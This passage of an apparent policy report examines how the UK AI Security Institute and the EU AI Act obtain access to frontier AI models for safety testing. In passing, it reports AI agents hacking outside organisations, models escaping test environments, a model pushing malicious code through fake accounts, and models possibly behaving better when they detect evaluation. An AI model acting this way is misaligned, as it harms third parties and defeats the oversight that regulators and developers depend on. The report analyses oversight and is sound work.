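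By 2025 some developers were giving AISI more access than an ordinary interface provides. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI let AISI and its American counterpart, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, probe the safeguards on their models. In September AISI had referred to "deep system access" from developers, which reportedly included versions of their models with safeguards turned off.

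AISI said this work was meant to improve governments' understanding of the risks and to help developers make their systems more secure. The second purpose gives companies a practical reason to cooperate, because a developer that lets skilled government testers probe its safeguards learns of weaknesses it can fix before criminals find them.

### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 led to a public dispute about whether the company had kept its Seoul commitments. More than 60 British politicians signed a letter about the commitments to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development and coordinated the letter, told Parliament that TIME magazine had since confirmed the letter's central point, that Google had not given AISI access to the model before release.

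Google shared the model with AISI afterwards. The company told TIME that it was meeting its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that AISI and other outside testers had examined the model.

Google had a reasonable case under the wording of the Seoul commitments, which require companies to assess a model before deploying it but let them decide which outside evaluators to involve and when. The politicians' complaint fits the Bletchley statement better, because participants there said that external tests should take place both before and after deployment. But that passage describes what governments would try to achieve and places no duty on any individual company. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so being close to the developer did not guarantee AISI early access either.

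### What AISI has found

AISI published an overview of its results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. PauseAI UK quotes many of its figures. On software tasks that would take a human expert over an hour, models' success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. In tests of self-replication, a model's ability to make working copies of itself, success rates rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025.

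The length of the cyber tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months, a rate equivalent to growing by a factor of about 2.8 each year. AISI's measurements therefore go out of date quickly, and losing access for even one generation of models would leave a large gap in the record.

AISI also reported finding "universal jailbreaks for every system we've tested", meaning methods that defeat a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. It found that the strength of safeguards varied considerably between models. This is useful to a developer that knows its own result, but a customer choosing between products would need to know which model did better.

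According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the technology department's annual report for 2025–26 credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. They also point to Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes use, including one in the United States.

These are substantial results for a body without legal powers, but it is harder to tell from the published totals whether the arrangement works. The total of more than 30 models tested by April 2026 does not show how many others AISI asked for and did not get, how many it received only after release, or how long its staff had to test each one. A count of vulnerabilities also does not show how many of them the developers fixed before launch.

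### The American request of September 2026

*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that AISI tested OpenAI's new model, Astra, the week it was released in early September 2026. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute at about the same time. Until then, the main doubt had been whether companies would choose to cooperate, but now the US government had become an obstacle as well.

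Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked for new models to be held back from AISI until after a US review. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day. A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official gave the reason as "because they're American companies" and called this the policy for every new frontier model.

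The request did not rule out British testing, but a delay shortly before a launch can have the same effect. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. If US agencies finished their review just before that date, AISI would have had no time for its own.

The US government reversed its position within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again give AISI early access without going against the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The usual figure of 17 days for the interruption is the time between the two newspaper reports, and the companies may have been following the request for longer. The reversal came too late for AISI to test the models launched in September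 before their release.

All of this happened even though the United States and the UK had promised, in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* on technology, to advance the partnership between their AI institutes, improve understanding of the most advanced models and exchange staff. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported fears in Britain that reviewing frontier AI would be left to the US government alone. The Bletchley and Seoul texts already tended in that direction, because both gave a special role to the government of a developer's home country.

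### Why access by consent has worked

Testing by agreement let Britain start quickly. AISI was testing models in 2024, while the EU's AI Act gave the Commission no enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models until August 2026. A British law would also have had to define which models it covered and what access it required, and legislators in 2023 would have had little experience to base those definitions on. AISI has since learned from working with developers what its testers need.

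Consent can also produce better cooperation. A law can more easily compel a company to provide a model than compel its engineers to explain how the model's filters work or suggest where they might be weak. AISI cannot fine anyone, so showing it an unfinished safeguard is less risky for a developer. In their 2025 work with AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI both gave it deeper access than the Seoul commitments required, which supports this argument.

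The third advantage of testing by agreement is that it can cover foreign companies' models. Britain has limited means of forcing these companies to share a model before they sell it in the UK. A legal right of access might also conflict with American law. For example, a British statute could not have lifted the temporary export restrictions that the United States imposed in June 2026, which essentially barred foreign users from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as Kelly reported.

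That example favours consent less than it appears to, because a willing developer could not have lifted the restrictions either. A legal right would make more difference where the developer is free to share a model and chooses not to, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It would also give a company a reason to resist an informal request from Washington, which is weaker than an export ban.

The benefits of consent also depend on companies and AISI having shared interests. Companies want to know how criminals might defeat their safeguards, so they have good reason to let AISI look for jailbreaks. They have less reason to reveal an embarrassing internal incident or show that a product is less safe than a rival's. AI failures in critical infrastructure, such as power and transport, would show how models behave outside a test, but PauseAI UK notes that AISI has to learn of them from public reports or from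 companies that volunteer the information.

### Whether dependence on goodwill discourages criticism

An institute that needs developers to invite it back may be reluctant to offend them. METR acknowledged that a similar concern had influenced how it drafted its report on the Hugging Face break-in. AISI has an additional difficulty because the British government also wants developers' investment and technology. The same minister signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that combined safety research with plans to use AI in public services. Anthropic's announcement came as the government dropped the word "safety" from AISI's name, and *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported the two together.

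There is good evidence that AISI can still criticise a developer's models. Its statement about universal jailbreaks covered every company that had let it test a system. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI also disagreed publicly with Anthropic in October 2026 about the Mythos 5 cyber test. Both found that Mythos 5 had been the most aggressive model in the tests, but they differed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being evaluated. AISI took the second position, which is much less flattering to Anthropic, within weeks of regaining early access to new models.

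The government has been more guarded about access itself. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office said only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", according to Jones. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, however, publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access to the model. But in 2024, 2025 and 2026, it was mainly journalists and campaigners who brought cases of missing or late access to public attention.

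Dependence on goodwill therefore seems to have affected what the government says about companies that withhold models more than it has affected AISI's technical findings. AISI could address part of the problem without new powers by publishing, for each major release, whether it asked for the model, when it received it and what kind of access it had. Developers might object, but the information would reveal little about how their models work.

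### The debate over AISI's purpose in late 2026

The interruption in September led to a wider argument about what AISI is for. In October, Taylor asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026), an article in *The House* magazine, whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. She wrote that it kept Britain in touch with American and Chinese progress while "treading a delicate path". In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called the lack of legal powers over model access a critical gap.

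Cavanaugh and Camilleri drew a different conclusion in November. They consider AISI highly effective but think that it "can no longer take privileged access for granted", and they want it to do more work that does not depend on seeing models early. They propose, among other things, that AISI help build up Britain's private evaluation industry. It could develop Inspect into a common standard and help set the requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure. The UK's national accreditation body would certify the firms that met them.

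They also suggest that AISI specialise in neglected research, such as ways to verify what AI developers are doing or to trace the actions of AI agents. They argue that Britain has an advantage here because AISI belongs to neither of the AI superpowers and could act as a neutral intermediary. Putting less emphasis on testing before release would free some staff, although they warn against overstretching the technical teams.

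This is a sensible plan for making AISI less vulnerable to the next refusal, but it would not replace the access that a refusal takes away. A private evaluator with British certification would still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and better research on verification would help only if companies agreed to let someone use it.

If Washington insisted on testing first, wider use of Inspect might help, because an American agency could run AISI's tests on the model and send Britain the results, in line with the Bletchley participants' plan to share findings. AISI would then depend on the American agency to run the tests properly and report everything it found.

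The AI Security Institute (AISI) can also test models with published weights without the developer's agreement. It found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Even if every American developer refused to cooperate, AISI could use such tests to estimate what their models had been able to do about half a year before. But it would learn nothing from them about the closed models' safeguards, and it could warn of a dangerous ability only after the public could already download a model that had it.

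## EU documentation duties and the first information requests

The UK's AISI has to ask developers for evidence about their models. In the EU, the AI Act requires providers to document much of that evidence and give it to the Commission on demand. Providers write the documents themselves, so the value of the documents to an authority depends on how much providers are required to record and how far officials can check it.

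### What every provider must record

Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose AI models, including those far from the frontier. The European Commission's *Article 53* shows that providers must write documentation for several readers.

| Document | Main contents | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | How the provider trained and tested the model, with the results | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
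| Integration documentation | The model's abilities and limits | Companies that build the model into their own products |
| Training data summary | The content used for training, set out on the AI Office's template | The public |
| Copyright policy | How the provider follows EU copyright law and respects opt-outs by rights holders | No recipient named in Article 53 |

Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. The provider must describe the model's intended tasks, architecture and size, and explain how it trained the model, including the main design choices and the reasons for them. It must also record where the training data came from, how it selected the data, and how much computing power and energy it used. For a model with systemic risk, the provider must add a detailed account of its tests, including the criteria, methods and results, and describe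 any adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave).

Officials often most need to know the reasons for a design choice. OpenAI's decision to count Astra's refusals as successes would belong in a record of such choices, next to the results it affected. But Annex XI requires descriptions and results, and an official who doubts a result will usually need the underlying logs as well.

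The provider must keep the technical documentation up to date but has to send it only on request. According to the European Commission's guidance, national authorities that need it can have the AI Office request it for them. Providers that release a model's weights under a free and open-source licence do not have to write the technical or integration documentation, unless the model has systemic risk. According to EUbusiness, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

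### The extra duties for models with systemic risk

The law firm CMS explains in CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that the Act identifies models with systemic risk mainly by the computing power used to train them, though the Commission can also designate a model because of its abilities. Article 55, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces, gives their providers four more duties. They must:

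- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, its release or its use
- report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

Article 55 does not require companies to write a safety report before release or to let outsiders test the model. Those measures are in the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice. Companies that do not sign the Code must show the Commission that they comply with the Act in some other adequate way. Meta declined to sign when the Code came out in July 2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

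A signatory first writes a safety and security framework describing its general approach. The framework defines tiers of risk, lists the safeguards each tier requires, and estimates when the company's models will reach the next tier. It also sets the points during development at which staff will run lighter tests, and names who is responsible for managing the risks. The company must finish the framework at least two weeks before release, give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finishing it, and then review it at least once a year.

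The Code also sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A company must send a first report within two days if a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It has ten days after a death and 15 after serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Commission has since published a template for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

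### The model report

The model report applies the framework to a single model. It describes what the model can do, how the company trained it, how people will use it, and which versions exist. The company must also justify its decision to go ahead by arguing in detail that the remaining risks are acceptable and stating the conditions under which that argument would fail. If a safety argument depends on a model's limited abilities, as METR thought Anthropic's did, officials could use a report that stated this condition openly to judge when to look again.

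The report also covers the tests, the access and time that internal and external testers had, and the company's safeguards. For each relevant evaluation, the company must attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Officials can use these to check whether they agree with the company's interpretation of the results.

But five samples will often miss a fault. If the scoring went wrong in a fifth of the runs, the chance that none of the five samples shows the error is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With 20 samples, it would fall to about 1%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should do so for important tests.

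The full report is due by the time the company places the model on the market. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it immediately sends an interim report with its reasons for going ahead and any major changes in the risks. The AI Office might therefore receive the test results three weeks after people in the EU start using the model. Even when the report is on time, the Code gives officials no period to read it before release and does not require the company to wait for their approval.

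A company must generally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It must also update the report when it has reason to think its argument about the risks no longer holds. If the reason is a planned change to the model, the company must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

A company may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it to, not merely because something is embarrassing or commercially sensitive. An American developer could therefore redact a finding if it were under a legal order to keep it secret, but not in response to an informal request from Washington like the one in September about AISI.

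The public sees less, because companies publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The difference could be large, as METR found when it compared the internal and public versions of Anthropic's risk report.

### Access for external evaluators under the Code

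Besides testing the model themselves, signatories must have qualified, independent evaluators test it before release. The Code lists what evaluators may need, such as output probabilities, the model's internal activity, its full reasoning text and the version with the fewest safeguards. It also suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests. Signatories must provide "adequate" access, but much of the list applies only "as appropriate", so a company can argue that a test does not need a certain kind of access. Charnock and colleagues proposed their three access levels to reduce this uncertainty.

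A company can skip external testing of a systemic risk in two situations. The first is when the model is at least as safe, with regard to that risk, as one that has already been through the full process. A minor update might qualify, but the company makes this judgement itself and the AI Office can only question it later. The second is when the company searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

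The definition of "qualified" matters a lot in practice because of the exception for failed searches. If the standard is very high, few evaluators will meet it and companies will use the exception more often, while a low standard could let a company choose a weak or friendly tester. The AI Office held a workshop on the subject and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

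After release, signatories must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning text and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models also applies. Companies agree not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission, and not to take legal action against evaluators who test responsibly. The commitment on legal action protects evaluators from one of the pressures of testing by invitation, although a company still chooses whom to admit.

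The AI Office does not get this access itself. Its officials learn what evaluators found from the model report, to which the company attaches any external reports that confidentiality agreements allow it to share. If an evaluator who signed a restrictive agreement finds a serious problem, the AI Office may never read the evaluator's own account of it. To learn more, officials can ask the company for information or use their separate power to evaluate the model.

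### How a request under Article 91 works

The Commission can ask a provider for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require. It can also ask for anything else it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. This can include logs, emails and test transcripts, provided officials can explain why they need them for that assessment.

Before requesting information, the AI Office may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the provider. This can save time if the office does not yet know which records exist, but it also lets the company know in advance what the officials are interested in. The Commission can skip the dialogue and send a request straight away.

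According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn the provider about fines for false or incomplete answers. The Act sets no standard deadline. Officials might allow a few days for an existing safety report and several weeks for records that staff must collect from many teams.

The provider or its representative must answer the request. Lawyers may answer on a client's behalf, but the client remains fully responsible for any errors or omissions. Documents go through EU SEND, a platform that the European Commission uses to protect their confidentiality and confirm who sent them.

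A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office and can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its own work. At least a third of the panel's members must support asking, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission then decides whether to send the request.

### Fines for silence or a misleading answer

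The Commission can fine a provider if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently failed to comply with a request, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

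For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the percentage gives the higher figure:

0.03 × €10 billion = €300 million

The €15 million figure applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine would equal 15% of its turnover.

These are maximum amounts. Before it can impose a fine, the Commission has to send the provider its preliminary findings. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a Commission regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026, then gives the provider at least 21 days to reply and lets it ask to see the file. The Commission can use its other powers without opening formal proceedings, so it can collect most of its evidence first.

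Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for breaching a safety duty and for giving a misleading answer about it. A company that successfully conceals a breach avoids both fines, so they deter lying only if officials have some chance of discovering the lie. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened one channel for whistleblowers and another for complaints. Officials could also find contradictions by comparing a company's answer with its incident reports or with what evaluators saw.

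### The first requests, August 2026

Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, says the first requests went out on 24 August. Two news outlets reported them on 26 August, so the date of 29 August that some sources give cannot be right. It may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, published that weekend.

The documents were titled "Simple request for information", though Mätzler comments that they were less simple than the title suggests. In EU competition law, the Commission can fine a company for giving a misleading answer to a "simple" request but not for failing to answer, and it must adopt a formal decision before it can compel a reply. The AI Act does not draw this distinction, but the Commission seems to be following a similar path in practice. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA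 de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, an interview with Virkkunen, the Commission can respond to silence with a second request, and a company that ignores that one risks a fine. This takes officials more time, but a fine would be easier to defend in court after two ignored requests than after one.

Accounts of who received the requests differ slightly. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, writes that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received questions about safety, security and how they train their models. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, while some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety. Consistent with Euractiv's account, Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions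 about Article 55.

The number 30 is therefore a poor guide to how many frontier developers had to account for their safety practices. The Commission has not named the recipients. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some for months. A developer that received no request may have satisfied officials informally, and outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

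On security, one of three subjects in the safety questions, the Commission asked how companies stop people, or an AI system, from stealing a model. Virkkunen later told the Act's scientific panel that the questions also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

The second subject was external evaluation. Officials asked how much access companies give outside evaluators and what they do with the resulting recommendations. Honest answers would show whether the Code's 20 business days are normal in practice. The third subject was how companies monitor the use of their models after release.

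Many of the copyright questions were about companies that had published only a thin summary of their training data, or none at all, or had not answered informal enquiries. The records that providers keep in private may also be poor, given how many neglected a public document.

In The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), a Commission spokesman described the requests as mostly about safety and copyright. The requests came before any formal investigation. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger rules on advanced AI, called them a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act. The requests are still useful because they give officials written answers to compare with later events.

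### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

By mid-October the AI Office had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about particular incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The incidents were the Hugging Face break-in, which involved OpenAI, and the unauthorised access to three organisations that Anthropic had disclosed in July.

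OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office judged insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. This is the clearest example so far of what the legal power adds, because AISI could only have asked again if it had found voluntary documents insufficient.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that officials wanted more detail about the breaches and wanted to know whether any organisation based in the EU had been affected. An effect on an EU organisation would bear on the Commission's authority as well as on the harm. Uuk's newsletter dates a request for more detail to November, which may have been a follow-up.

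Both companies replied. In early December a spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing their answers and had so far "only sent requests for information". People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal proceedings could open in December or January. Neither the questions nor the answers are public, so outsiders cannot judge whether the replies were complete.

In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Soares writes that the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not file the report the Act required. A request for information cannot easily correct such an omission, because officials must know roughly what happened before they can ask about it. The admission also shows that the Commission believes the duty to report covers incidents during testing, though many lawyers doubt that it does.

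### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

The lawyers base their main argument on the wording of the Act. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on AI models before they reach the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". On a plain reading, the Act doesn't cover an unreleased model that escapes during an internal test until the company places it on the market.

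Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models that are still being tested. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around when a product enters the market. This approach works well for a faulty kettle, which harms nobody until someone buys it, but an AI agent can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it.

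The Commission takes a much broader view. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that Virkkunen has also said the existing rules are adequate to deal with rogue agents.

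Other parts of the Act give this view good support. Article 55 expressly includes risks from a model's development, which a provider could hardly assess if its duties began only at release. Article 53 requires records of training and testing, which also take place before release. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles.

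The two sets of provisions are consistent if releasing a model triggers the duties and the duties then also cover its earlier development. A company that sells a model in the EU must be able to show that it managed the risks while building it. This reading gives the Commission a strong case over a model the company later released, but a much weaker one over a model it abandoned. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved in the Hugging Face break-in. However serious the incident was, the duties may never have applied to that model if OpenAI never placed it on the EU market.

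The Commission could answer that many "unreleased models" are versions of released ones. Its 2025 guidelines for providers treat everything a company develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. If an earlier version was already on sale in the EU, a test of a new version would take place after the model was placed on the market. Whether this argument works for OpenAI or Anthropic depends on how they built the models involved, which a request for information is well suited to find out.

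The research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which suggests a different answer. The agents did reach real organisations, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. The companies intended to keep their models inside a simulation, so an accidental escape fits the definition poorly. AISI's test of Mythos 5, which deliberately allowed internet access, would be closer, though nobody planned to involve real people there either.

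Officials may not need to settle this question to get answers. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU, and they must protect those models and assess their risks. A company probably uses many of the same security practices, test environments and staff for its released and unreleased models. Asking how an agent escaped therefore helps officials assess whether the company complies with its duties for the models it sells. The dispute will matter more if the Commission tries to fine a company for the escape itself. Stanciuc reports that officials might treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would put the exemption directly before the courts.

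The Commission has already claimed some power to act before release through its August regulation, which allows urgent interim measures where there is initial evidence of a breach, in particular to prevent a company from making a model available on the market. But an implementing regulation cannot extend the Act, and a power to block a release is different from a power to supervise research. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that providers could respond to market restrictions by saying they had shut down the model and were using another. He suggests holding companies to their commitments under the Code and clarifying which measures regulators could demand, such as limits on internet access until a company has fixed a safety problem.

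### Models that a company never offers in the EU

A company that blocks EU customers from the start can argue that it has never placed its model on the EU market. CMS considers it unclear whether the Act would cover a model that is unavailable in the EU but is used to hack systems there.

One possible basis is a clause that extends the Act to foreign companies when the output of their AI system is used in the EU. But the clause refers to AI systems, meaning complete products or tools, while Articles 53 and 55 apply to providers of models. The clause might therefore let authorities pursue the company behind a hacking tool without giving the AI Office a right to the model's safety records. Counting an attack on a victim as "use" of an output would also be a bold interpretation.

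The Commission would have a better argument for applying the Act to some models used internally. Under Recital 97, the Act's duties should not apply to a provider's own model if the provider uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) discusses this passage. If a developer used a secret model to run a service that it sells to Europeans, the Commission could argue that the model was effectively on the EU market. It would have more difficulty arguing this about a model that only helps the company's researchers build the next one.

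If a company neither sells a model in the EU nor uses it to serve customers there, the AI Office can still ask for information about it but, like AISI, depends on the developer's voluntary cooperation. This gap is most serious when a company considers a model too dangerous for general release, because withholding the model from the EU market may also prevent the AI Office from obtaining its safety records.

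## The EU power to enter the model itself

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office test a provider's model when documents don't answer a question, and a provider that refuses can be fined. Officials can ask for anything from an ordinary interface to the weights, depending on the purpose of the test. The AI Office had not publicly used this power by early December 2026. The UK's AISI has tested dozens of models without a legal right to access any of them.

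### The two grounds for an evaluation

Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model either to check whether the provider complies with the Act or to investigate a systemic risk.

Officials can evaluate any general-purpose model for compliance, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. Suppose a provider says that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks and sends the test logs as proof. If officials can't tell from the logs whether the model has the ability to help, even though it refuses, they have a reason to ask for access to it.

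Officials can evaluate systemic risk only in models in the Act's top category, but Article 92 does not require them to request documents first. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, told the Commission that access to a model should be a last resort. That is a fair description of compliance evaluations, but not of systemic risk investigations.

On either ground, the procedure has five steps:

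1. The AI Office consults the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Board has no veto.
2. The office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.
3. The Commission sends a request for access. It must give the legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and warn of fines for refusal.
4. The provider gives access within the deadline.
5. Officials, or independent experts whom the Commission has appointed, carry out the evaluation.

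BSA, a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted the dialogue to be compulsory. It argued that officials might find the answers they needed in a company's existing processes and documents (BSA, 2026). The Commission kept the dialogue optional. Compulsory dialogue could have prevented some needless requests, but it would also have given every company early notice of what officials suspected.

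### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Act specifically mentions a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel as a reason to investigate a systemic risk. The panel can send one when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The AI Office does not have to wait for an alert, but having one would make an evaluation easier to justify if the provider objected.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is its vice-chair, according to Uuk. The panel is still new. Its second regular meeting, on 23 November 2026, was its first in person, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

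In October, members told Virkkunen that leading developers were investing in increasingly powerful models without adequate cybersecurity and safety practices. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, they also thought that many incidents might be going unreported and that more capable models tended to drift further from their design objectives. These concerns are about the whole industry, so to issue a qualified alert, the panel would have to connect them to a particular model and give its reasons.

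Unreported incidents make this harder, because the panel has no access of its own to models and has to go through the Commission for information.

### From one sentence to a list

Article 92(3) describes the access itself in a single sentence. The Commission can request it through APIs, the interfaces that let other software use a model, "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) names many more possibilities:

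- Interfaces let officials send the model questions and collect its answers.
- Internal access could include the tools and model versions that a company's own staff use, although the regulation does not define the term.
- Source code would let officials check how the company scored a test or how a filter works.
- With the weights, they could run and alter the model without relying on the company's machines.
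- Access to the hosting infrastructure would help them confirm that they were testing the same version that customers use.
- If they could inspect and modify the system's state, they might suppress the internal activity behind a refusal and see what the model does next.

The access may also include "all levels of access granted to employees", and even this is not an upper limit under the regulation. Officials could therefore ask to use a new research tool as soon as a developer's staff had it, without waiting for the Commission to change the rules. But the standard varies between companies, and a careful developer that gives its staff little access would have less to share under this heading than a careless one. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reports that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, made a similar objection to the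 draft.

The regulation does not mention versions of a model without safeguards. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), the Future of Life Institute had asked the Commission to mention them. Even so, officials can probably obtain such a version if the company's employees have one. It is less clear that they could make a company build one.

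A company must also make sure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes an appropriate evaluation. A low query limit could be such a constraint, and the Commission can prevent this by setting minimum requirements for latency and throughput in its request. For example, officials who wanted to finish 300,000 trials in five days would need to run 2,500 an hour, day and night. They could write that figure into the request instead of negotiating for it during the test.

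The regulation sets no minimum length for an evaluation. The Future of Life Institute had asked for evaluation periods that matched the model's complexity and risk, with more time where the experts needed it. Instead, the Commission decides the length case by case. This gives it more freedom than a private evaluator has, but also lets it rush an evaluation if it is short of staff.

### How the text changed after consultation

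The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. The final version kept almost all the access powers but gave providers somewhat more protection.

| Subject | Article 92 | Draft, March 2026 | Final regulation, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of access | Interfaces and other "appropriate" means, including source code | Adds internal access, weights, hosting infrastructure and the system's state | Keeps the longer list |
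| Purpose of access | The request must give a purpose and reasons | No separate test of necessity, according to BSA | Access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives |
| The provider's logs | No mention | The Commission may require the provider to "disable and remove" them | The Commission may require the provider to disable them |
| Experts' earlier contracts | Experts must be independent | The previous 12 months | At least the previous 12 months |
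| Objections to an expert | No mention | No formal right, according to CCIA Europe | The provider may submit reasoned observations |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | Outside Article 92 | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |

The Commission left two of BSA's practical objections largely unresolved. Many providers run their models on other companies' cloud platforms and may have no right to give officials access, and if a developer has published the weights, thousands of other people may be running the model on their own machines. BSA wanted the rule to cover only infrastructure that the provider owns or controls, with a separate procedure for hosting companies. The final text still refers simply to the infrastructure used to host the model, so a cloud company could dispute whether it has to cooperate.

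BSA also objected to the word "modify", arguing that Article 92 provides a power to evaluate and that officials might alter a live model. The final text refers to modifying the system's state "during interaction with the model", which suggests temporary changes within a test. Officials would rarely need to change the copy that customers use, but the regulation does not expressly rule it out.

### Whether the regulation goes further than the Act

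The Commission may use an implementing regulation to settle the details of a power the Act gives it, but not to create a new power. The dispute is over whether matters such as access to weights and employee-level access are details of the existing power or new powers.

On the narrow reading, Article 92(3) mentions interfaces first because they should be the normal method. CCIA Europe wanted officials to use deeper access only where an interface and documents were insufficient. It noted that another article of the Act limits the AI Office to data strictly necessary for its work. BSA argued that officials could do everything they needed through controlled interfaces, joint tests or secure hardware that stays in the developer's custody. It added that even the Code of Practice does not require companies to give evaluators the weights.

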